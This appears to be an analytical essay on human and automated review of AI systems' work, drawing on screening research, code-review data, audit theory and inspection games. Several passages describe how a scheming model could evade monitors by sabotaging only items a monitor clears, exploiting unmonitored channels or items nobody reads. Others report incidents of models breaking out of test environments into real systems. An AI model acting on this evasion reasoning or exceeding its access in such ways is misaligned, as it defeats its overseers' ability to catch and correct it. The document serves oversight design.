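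Readers do not always defer to the first reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had read first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a colleague) because the AI raised more false alarms.

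The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them detect suspicious areas.

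| | With AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the AI group was clearly no worse. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancer is rare in screening and the readers were professionals at work, so the trial is good evidence that automation bias need not cancel out the benefit of a machine's help.

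The Swedish screening study is a weaker guide to monitoring a strong model, because tumours don't adapt to the software used to detect them. If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful items when the monitor is right and 20% when it is wrong, which is roughly how often Dratsch's inexperienced readers gave correct ratings, then a monitor that is right about 90% of harmful items leaves reviewers recognising 74% overall. But a strong model that can predict which items the monitor will clear can limit its sabotage to those, and reviewers would recognise only 20% of it. The Swedish researchers could also count the cancers that screening had missed, because most of them eventually cause symptoms, whereas missed sabotage may never be discovered.

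Having people review each item before they see the computer's output may reduce the bias. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people searching mammograms for rare cancers missed fewer when the computer's marks appeared after their search than when the marks appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared people's diagnoses before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Wrong opinions lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, though by 9.6 for students. Reviewers could similarly record a verdict before they see the monitor's score, but many would still know that the monitor had flagged the item unless the developer mixed in unflagged items.

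### Planting known cases

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at and filming them while they searched. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people which object looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present, did remove the effect, but it came back as soon as they had to decide whether the chosen object really was a target. Reviewers asked to pick the most suspicious record in a batch would presumably have the same problem when they had to decide whether that record was actually harmful.

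The most promising remedy is to plant known targets among the real cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that of seven changes tried in the 2007 luggage experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets instead. In their first experiment, people searched 250 pictures for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 pictures that all contained a T raised the prevalence to 25%, and people then found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. A later experiment indicated that the benefit came from people believing targets were more common, and that feedback alone could not explain it.

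The same researchers also tested planted cases that don't resemble the real ones, this time asking people to look for either a T or an O. Detection of a letter improved most when every planted target was that letter, but detection of the other letter then did not improve at all. Eye-tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because planted targets led people to look first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, not because people inspected more of the picture or accepted weaker evidence.

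A developer who planted only crude backdoors would train reviewers to find crude backdoors, but the reviewers might be no better than before at finding other kinds of flaws.

The developer can also use planted cases to measure h, since it knows which items are harmful. Suppose a team that reads 50 flagged records a week also receives five planted ones. The team then spends about a tenth of its reading on tests, and after 20 weeks it has judged 100 planted records. If it recognised 70 of them as harmful, the true recognition rate for records like these probably lies between 60% and 78%.

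Airports have used this method for decades. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs into passengers' bags and record whether the screener reacts. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at one European airport, where 2.9% of bags contained a projected threat. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint.

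Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real items, so the method distinguishes better screeners from worse ones. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. In an earlier study, screeners considered about a third of projected images unrealistic, and some of those are recognizable as fake. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats should not be expected to catch 90% of real ones.

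Measuring how well an individual performs takes many tests. At first, about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough ranking, but the number needed rose as screeners improved. Decisions about a person's job would have required 214 tests on average. If five reviewers split five planted records a week, each would take about two years to reach 100.

Planted cases can also make reviewers less vigilant. When the machine reports that it projected nothing into a suspicious bag, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests as well. The closest equivalent for an AI developer might be records from models trained to sabotage, which look like ordinary work and are hard to recognise as tests. An older alternative is to have a second person read each item. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting cases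 detected no more cancers than double reading.

### From pictures to code and transcripts

The measured effects of prevalence, the results on planted cases and the medical experiments on automation bias all come from studies that used images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists the tasks in which researchers have found the low-prevalence effect, from letters on a screen to skin lesions, and all are visual.

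The shift in evidence threshold seems the most likely to carry over, because it depends on what people expect, and older experiments found a similar shift when people listened for rare sounds. Skimming a long file is the obvious equivalent of stopping a search early. But judging an agent's action partly involves deciding where to set the boundary of acceptable behavior, and rarity can have the opposite effect on that decision. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuous range without feedback. As clear examples of a category became rarer, people began to include borderline ones. Reviewers also seldom learn whether they were right, so some may start objecting to harmless oddities, which would waste the audit budget rather than let sabotage through.

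There is little direct evidence from text review. The testers who approved more dangerous commands later in a session fit the pattern, but tiredness could also explain their behavior. In three studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checking records of AI agents' work missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. None of these findings isolates the effect of prevalence, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on overseeing AI is mostly conceptual work and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

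In the hospital study, the share of cancers found fell from 88% to 70%, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.65 standard deviations in the evidence threshold. If the effect did carry over at that strength, a recognition rate of 50%, measured on reviewers who saw as many harmful items as harmless ones, would fall to about 26%. In the earlier example with c = 0.9 and s = 0.8, the checks would then catch 19 harmful items out of 100 instead of 36. The loss would be smaller for reviewers who read only flagged records, because a good monitor raises the share of harmful items among the records they receive.

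## What a limited audit budget leaves unread

Reviewers can only recognise harm in items they read. How many they read depends on the hours available, the time each item takes and the number of items the AI system produces. If a team has H hours a week, spends m minutes on each item and faces N items, then

share read = 60H / (m × N)

Five auditors who each read for 20 hours a week and spend ten minutes on each item can read 600 items a week. That is 6% of the strong model's output if it produces 10,000 items a week, and 0.6% if it produces 100,000.

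### How review falls behind

AI tools can increase the amount of work to be reviewed much faster than a company can find reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes, which a colleague normally approves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records on 802 developers. Among the 564 with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

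| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers commented on roughly two thirds more changes but still fell behind. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Changes also took more reading, since their median length grew from 35 lines to 61.

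The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not fall. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. It would be an even poorer guide to sabotage, because developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller increases.

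Review is also limited in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged changes people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce the work. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each one, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 13% of developers reported using AI to decide which pull requests deserve their attention, but the results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume.

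A small weekly shortfall in reading grows into a long delay. If a monitor flags 60 records a week and reviewers read 50, the backlog after a year is 520 records, which would take them more than ten weeks to read.

Anthropic had a backlog of this kind with its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and flawed ones accumulated faster than staff could fix or remove them. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed a flag as a false alarm, and the flawed environment stayed in training.

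In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. A freeze reduces reviewers' workload by lowering N, but the developer loses output while it lasts.

### What a filter can do

A developer that wants to keep producing needs a filter, and even a mediocre one saves a great deal of reading. If one item in 100,000 is harmful and each item takes ten minutes to review, one reviewer would need nearly 17,000 hours to read all 100,000, or more than eight years of full-time work.

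Now suppose a trusted model passes on 100 of the 100,000 items and has an 80% chance of including the harmful one. The 100 items then contain 0.8 harmful items on average, so reviewers read

100 / 0.8 = 125

items for each real case. That takes about 21 hours. If they recognise only half of the real cases they read, they need about 42 hours for each one they catch.

The filter has raised the prevalence of harmful items 800-fold, from 0.001% to 0.8%, but more than 99% of what reviewers read is still harmless. Because harmful items are so rare, reviewers may miss more of them.

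When harmful items are this rare, the amount people have to read depends almost entirely on how often the filter flags harmless items. The two versions of the checker in Claude Code's auto mode provide realistic error rates. Anthropic built the checker to block actions, not to choose what people read, so this table only illustrates what such rates would mean if one in 100,000 items were harmful.

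| Filter | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items flagged | Items read per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1% | 80% | 125 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 83% | about 480 |
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 8.5% | 93% | about 9,100 |

The first stage alone catches about an eighth more harmful items than both stages together, but reviewers would have to read 19 times as much per harmful item caught.

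With a fixed audit budget, the more sensitive filter can catch fewer harmful items. The five reviewers, who together read 600 items a week, could read all of the about 400 items that both stages flagged in a batch of 100,000. The first stage alone would flag about 8,500, of which they could read 7%. If they picked those at random, a harmful item would have a less than 7% chance of reaching a reviewer, compared with 83% if both stages had to flag it. The escalation rate s should therefore count only the flagged items that reviewers read.

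### Reading many items quickly or a few slowly

Reviewers also have to decide how long to spend on each item. Suppose they have 100 hours for 10,000 items, one of which is harmful, and that the chance of recognising it after t hours of reading is

h(t) = 1 − e^(−t)

On this curve, a reviewer has a 22% chance of recognising the harm after 15 minutes and a 63% chance after an hour. Each extra minute raises the chance by less than the one before. The team could read 400 items for 15 minutes each or 100 items for an hour each.

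If they choose items at random, the 400 quick reads have a 4% chance of including the harmful item, and the 100 slow reads have a 1% chance. If a trusted model ranks the items first, the harmful one might be in the top 100 with probability 0.8 and in the top 400 with probability 0.9. Multiplying by the recognition rate gives the chance of catching it:

| | Chosen at random | Taken from the top of the ranking |
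|---|---|---|
| 400 items, 15 minutes each | 0.88% | 20% |
| 100 items, 1 hour each | 0.63% | 51% |

When items are selected at random, quick reading works better because every unread item is as promising as the current one. A reviewer would do better to spend the next 15 minutes on a new item than to continue with the same one. But even skimming all 10,000 items for 36 seconds each would give a chance of detection of just under 1%.

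With the ranking, reading the top 100 items slowly is much better than reading the top 400 quickly. Reading the next 300 items adds only 0.1 to the chance of including the harmful one, while cutting the time per item to a quarter lowers the chance of recognizing it from 63% to 22%. Quick reading would be better only if the harmful item were at least 2.9 times as likely to be in the top 400 as in the top 100, and in this example it is 1.1 times as likely.

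A very good ranking would justify reading even fewer items. Reading the top 50 items for two hours each would beat the 51% if the harmful item had more than a 58% chance of being among them.

These results depend on the shape of the curve. In the example, the first minute is the most productive. That may be true of a short command, but it is doubtful for a change that spans several files. Suppose reviewers need 12 minutes to understand an item before they have any chance of spotting the harm, and the same curve applies after that. Slow reading then does better even with random selection, at 0.55% against 0.20%. A developer could estimate the real curve by planting known harmful items and varying how long reviewers get to read them.

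A reviewer may be unable to see some flaws, however long they look. If half of the harmful items have such flaws, all four figures in the table fall by half, and the better choice in each column stays the same.

### Why some audits should be random

The 51% in the example depends on the trusted model. If that model is misaligned and ranks the harmful item near the bottom, reviewers who read only the top 100 have no chance of finding it. Random selection gives them the same small chance whatever the trusted model does.

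Suppose reviewers read 1% of items at random and recognise half of the harmful ones they read. Each harmful item then has a 0.5% chance of being caught. That is too small to be much use against a single harmful act, but the chance of catching the strong model at least once grows if it keeps misbehaving. A model that sabotaged about 140 items would have an even chance of being caught at least once, and one that sabotaged 1,000 would be caught more than 99% of the time.

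Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the same reasoning to their worry that staff at AI companies approve work they no longer understand. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, without AI help, and delay any release that depends on it if nobody can explain it. With a limited budget, the auditors could choose much of the work by its importance or by signs of careless review, but would pick some at random to track trends.

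If a share x of all work would fail an audit, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability d is

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − x)

The first three rows of this table come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last row applies the formula to the rare harmful item from the earlier examples.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
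| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 69,000 | about 230,000 | about 460,000 |

These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the numbers roughly double. Seventeen audits a quarter could reveal that staff across a company have lost track of their work, but no realistic number of random audits would find rare sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues also note that auditors have to rely more on warning signs when failures are rarer.

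Random audits can also estimate how much harm the ranking misses, which reading only the top of the list never can. Suppose a trusted model flags 100 of 10,000 items, and reviewers find 30 harmful items among them. The reviewers also read 200 of the 9,900 unflagged items, chosen at random, and find two that are harmful. Scaling up gives an estimate of

2/200 × 9,900 = 99

harmful items among the unflagged ones. The trusted model would then have flagged only 30 out of about 129, or 23%.

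The estimate is rough, because finding two harmful items in 200 is compatible with anything from about 12 to 350 harmful items in the unflagged pile. The trusted model could therefore have flagged anywhere from 8% to 71% of the harmful items. Automation bias may also make the estimate too low, unless the developer mixes the unflagged items into the ordinary queue without labeling them.

Even if reviewers read 300 unflagged items and find none harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% of the pile, or 99 harmful items. If they recognise only half of the harmful items they read, the limit doubles to nearly 200. The sample would make widespread sabotage unlikely but would not rule out a few dozen cases.

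Auditors can get more from the same hours by sampling some kinds of work more heavily than others, a form of stratified sampling. They might read one in ten changes to security code and one in 200 changes to internal documentation. To estimate how many changes were harmful overall, they would count each harmful security change they found as ten and each harmful documentation change as 200.

Setting aside some time for random audits only slightly lowers the chance of catching the harmful item. If the reviewers with 100 hours spent 90 of them on the top 100 items, that chance would fall from 51% to 47%, leaving ten hours to check the trusted model.

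### Audits as a deterrent

So far, the strong model has behaved the same way whatever the reviewers did, but a model that knows about the audits might change its behaviour in response. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who may be tempted to break a rule. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir survey the theory and its applications, including arms control and financial auditing, in *Inspection Games* (2002).

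In the basic game, the developer chooses whether to read each item, and the model simultaneously chooses whether to sabotage it. The developer spends k to read an item and loses L, which is larger than k, if sabotage goes uncaught. The model gains g from uncaught sabotage and loses b if it is caught. We assume at first that anyone who reads a sabotaged item recognises the sabotage and prevents the damage. Each cell gives the developer's payoff, then the model's.

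| | Model works honestly | Model sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reads the item | −k, 0 | −k, −b |
| Developer does not read it | 0, 0 | −L, g |

Neither player can settle on one choice. If the developer reads everything, the model does best to work honestly. But reading an honest model's work is wasted effort, so the developer stops, and sabotage becomes the model's best choice again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each player chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other indifferent between its options.

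Let a be the probability that the developer reads an item. The model is indifferent when its expected gain from sabotage equals its expected loss:

(1 − a) × g = a × b, so a = g / (g + b)

Let v be the probability that the model sabotages. The developer is indifferent when the cost of reading equals the expected damage from not reading:

k = v × L, so v = k / L

If being caught is nine times as bad for the model as success is good, the developer reads 10% of items. If reading an item takes one hour and undetected sabotage does as much damage as losing 1,000 hours, the model sabotages one item in 1,000.

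In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty for the model lets the developer read fewer items but leaves the rate of sabotage at k/L. Cheaper review lowers that rate, because the developer is then willing to read items that are less likely to be sabotaged.

With reviewers who recognise a share h of the sabotage they read, both probabilities rise:

a = g / (h(g + b)) and v = k / (hL)

At a recognition rate of h = 0.5, the developer in the example has to read 20% of items, and the model sabotages one in 500. A developer that cannot read the required share cannot deter sabotage in this game, because the model always expects to gain more from sabotage than it loses. At the same recognition rate, the five reviewers who read 6% of 10,000 items would catch 3% of the sabotage. To deter the model, its loss from being caught would have to be at least 32 times its gain from success.

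A developer can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance, which game theorists call inspector leadership. If it announces that it will read a random selection of items slightly larger than the share a, and the model believes this, honest work becomes the model's best choice on every item. The developer can reveal the rate but has to keep secret which items it will read.

The game fits a scheming model much better than a model whose misalignment appears only in some contexts, which may not weigh the consequences. It is also unclear how much a model would lose by being caught. Retraining or replacement might matter to a model with long-term aims, but a model that already expects to be replaced soon has little to lose. If the loss from being caught, b, were only a ninth of the gain from going undetected, g, the developer would have to read 90% of items to deter the model, even with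 perfect reviewers.

Deterrence also fails if the model can tell which items nobody will ever read.

### Records that nobody could have selected

Any audit, ranked or random, starts from a list of records, which statisticians call the sampling frame. Items missing from the list cannot be selected. Two cases at Anthropic in 2026 show how much can be missing.

Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran. Anthropic writes that for the rest it generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. It examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found the three incidents in which models broke into real systems. The earliest dated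 from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his earlier questions. He wanted to know which period, models and kinds of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic could not confirm this, and a week later it disclosed a fourth incident, from January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*).

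The July search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic says that, to save time, it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The January incident was not among the 141,006 runs, so reading them more carefully could not have revealed it.

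Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many other evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents that work for other agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

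People could not have done this reading, since at ten minutes a transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take about 770 people a full year. The result is evidence against further break-ins of the same kind, but it is hard to say how strong. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four known incidents about 5% of the time, and the staff who designed this search already knew what those four looked like. The search looked for internet access, so it provides little evidence about sabotage that stayed within the company's own systems.

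The other case concerns people who might misuse a model, but a misaligned model could benefit from the same kind of gap. Anthropic runs classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer.

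After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

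Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. The evidence for this depends heavily on Sonnet 5, which had flagged every transcript in the table. The random sample of 30 could show whether those flags were sound, but staff would have needed a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate what Sonnet 5 had missed. Even if they had read 3,000 exchanges from that group and found no misuse, the upper limit on the rate of misuse would have been one in 1,000, or about 133,000 exchanges.

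Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, also attributes this change to the gap. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps the company does not know about.

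Uneven coverage matters most when a model sabotages repeatedly. If checks cover 90% of activity and the gaps are small and scattered, a model that sabotages ten items will almost certainly have some of them checked. If the unchecked 10% is a single channel and the model sabotages all ten items there, none of them will be checked.

A standard way for financial auditors to look for unrecorded sales is to start from an independent source, such as shipping documents, and check that each shipment appears in the company's accounts. An AI developer could similarly compare, for each channel, the number of transcripts in its monitoring system with the number of requests its computers processed. Anthropic found its missing evaluation runs in a roughly similar way, when staff assembled the records for a different purpose.

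A developer could also send a planted harmful item through each channel and check whether it reaches a reviewer. On the contractor platforms, one such item might have exposed the faulty setting in the first week. This check needs far fewer planted items than measuring how well reviewers recognise harm, since a single missing item reveals the problem.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of AI agents. Wider coverage gives reviewers more to read. If a developer goes from covering a quarter of its activity to covering all of it, a monitor with the same cut-off will flag about four times as many records. A team that can read only 50 a week has to raise the cut-off, which lowers s. The change is usually still worth making. With c = 0.25 and s = 0.8, a harmful item reaches a reviewer 20% of the time, so full coverage improves the chance as long as s stays above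 0.2.

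## Reviewers who have reasons not to report what they find

A reviewer can recognise that an item is harmful and still let it through. Objecting may delay a launch, annoy a colleague or lose a client, while silence often costs the reviewer nothing. The chain of checks therefore needs one more factor, the *reporting rate* r, which is the chance that a reviewer who recognises harm reports it:

P(caught) = c × s × h × r

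In the running example, the checks catch 36 of 100 harmful items if reviewers report everything they recognise. If reviewers report only 70% of what they recognise (r = 0.7), the checks catch 25.

More reading time and better training can raise h but do little to raise r. The experiments on code review and scientific papers don't measure r, because their participants had nothing to lose by reporting a flaw. Better evidence about r comes from industries where companies pay their own inspectors.

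### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But an auditor with a reputation for leniency could still expect more business. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, so auditors probably skipped some measurements.

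Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without notice.
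4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Near the end, the engineers also took readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The last row of this table follows from the other two.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' readings over the legal limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Auditors' readings over the legal limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
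| Violations that auditors reported, at most | 35% | 86% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme.

Many of the old readings look invented. For soot and other fine particles, 73% of auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Some auditors may never have seen the violations they failed to report, because they never took the measurements. A reviewer who approves a record without opening it also avoids unwelcome findings.

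Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system. The worst polluters accounted for most of the drop, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect, because plants under the old system had a few extreme readings.

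### Bias in auditors who mean to be honest

The Gujarat auditors must have known that the readings they made up were false, but other auditors may sincerely reach the conclusion that suits their client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that they worked for an outside investor.

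Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. They also valued the company's position somewhat more favourably, but that difference could be due to chance. The approval gap is modest, but the auditors had no real client or fee to sway them, and they had reason to be careful. Their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

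A second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside. Volunteers acted as buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. The agents gave a public opinion on its value and then a private estimate that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if the private estimate was close to an expert panel's. Their private estimates were biased too, and Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed what they had said in public. The reward was small, but the agents had nothing to lose by answering honestly in private.

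*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction, because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In the chain's terms, a conflict of interest can lower h as well as r. Punishing silence may work on a reviewer who knows an item is harmful, but it has much less effect on one who has sincerely concluded that the item is fine.

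### METR and the companies it reviews

An AI company can have power over an outside evaluator without paying it, because the company controls access to its own models, records and staff. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has been unusually open about this.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR nevertheless described several limits on its independence:

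- A company could leave the exercise without any public notice, up to the point where it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
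- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It stands by its conclusions.

If METR held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, readers couldn't tell, because a careful evaluator would also leave out many weakly supported claims. Letting companies withdraw silently could also distort the overall picture, because a company that expected a bad result could leave, and readers would see only the companies that stayed.

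Similar concerns affected an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and said OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

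Anthropic widened METR's access in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover.

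Anthropic signed a separate agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic permits its employees to share confidential information with METR under the agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension.

Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which appeared about two weeks apart, were done under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under the old terms. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) was part of a high-access assessment.

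| Published | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| 5 November | The internal risk report and extensive other confidential data | Could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose this |

Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, but METR stated that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk from the November review (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). An evaluator that sees more confidential information will probably rely on more findings it cannot publish. The evaluator was better informed in November, and readers knew that important material was missing, but they had to take more of the argument on trust.

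Under the new terms, METR still disagreed publicly with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. But METR still depends on the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to withdraw. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms, but the terms change neither point.

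Other evaluators have weaker rights to publish. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, which covers narrow investigations, need the company's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier.

### Deadlines and false alarms inside a company

A reviewer on the company's own staff depends on it for a salary and has to work with the people whose launch an objection would delay. A simple model shows how this can affect what they report. Suppose the reviewer thinks an item is harmful with probability p. A false alarm costs the reviewer F, in lost time or reputation. Letting a harmful item through costs the reviewer M, but only if someone later discovers it, which happens with probability e. Reporting is the better choice for the reviewer when

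p × e × M > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged,

p > F / (F + eM)

This table shows how sure a reviewer has to be before reporting is worthwhile, if M is 20. In the last column, a deadline has made a false alarm three times as bad.

| Chance that someone discovers a miss (e) | Ordinary week (F = 1) | Before a deadline (F = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 5% | 50% | 75% |

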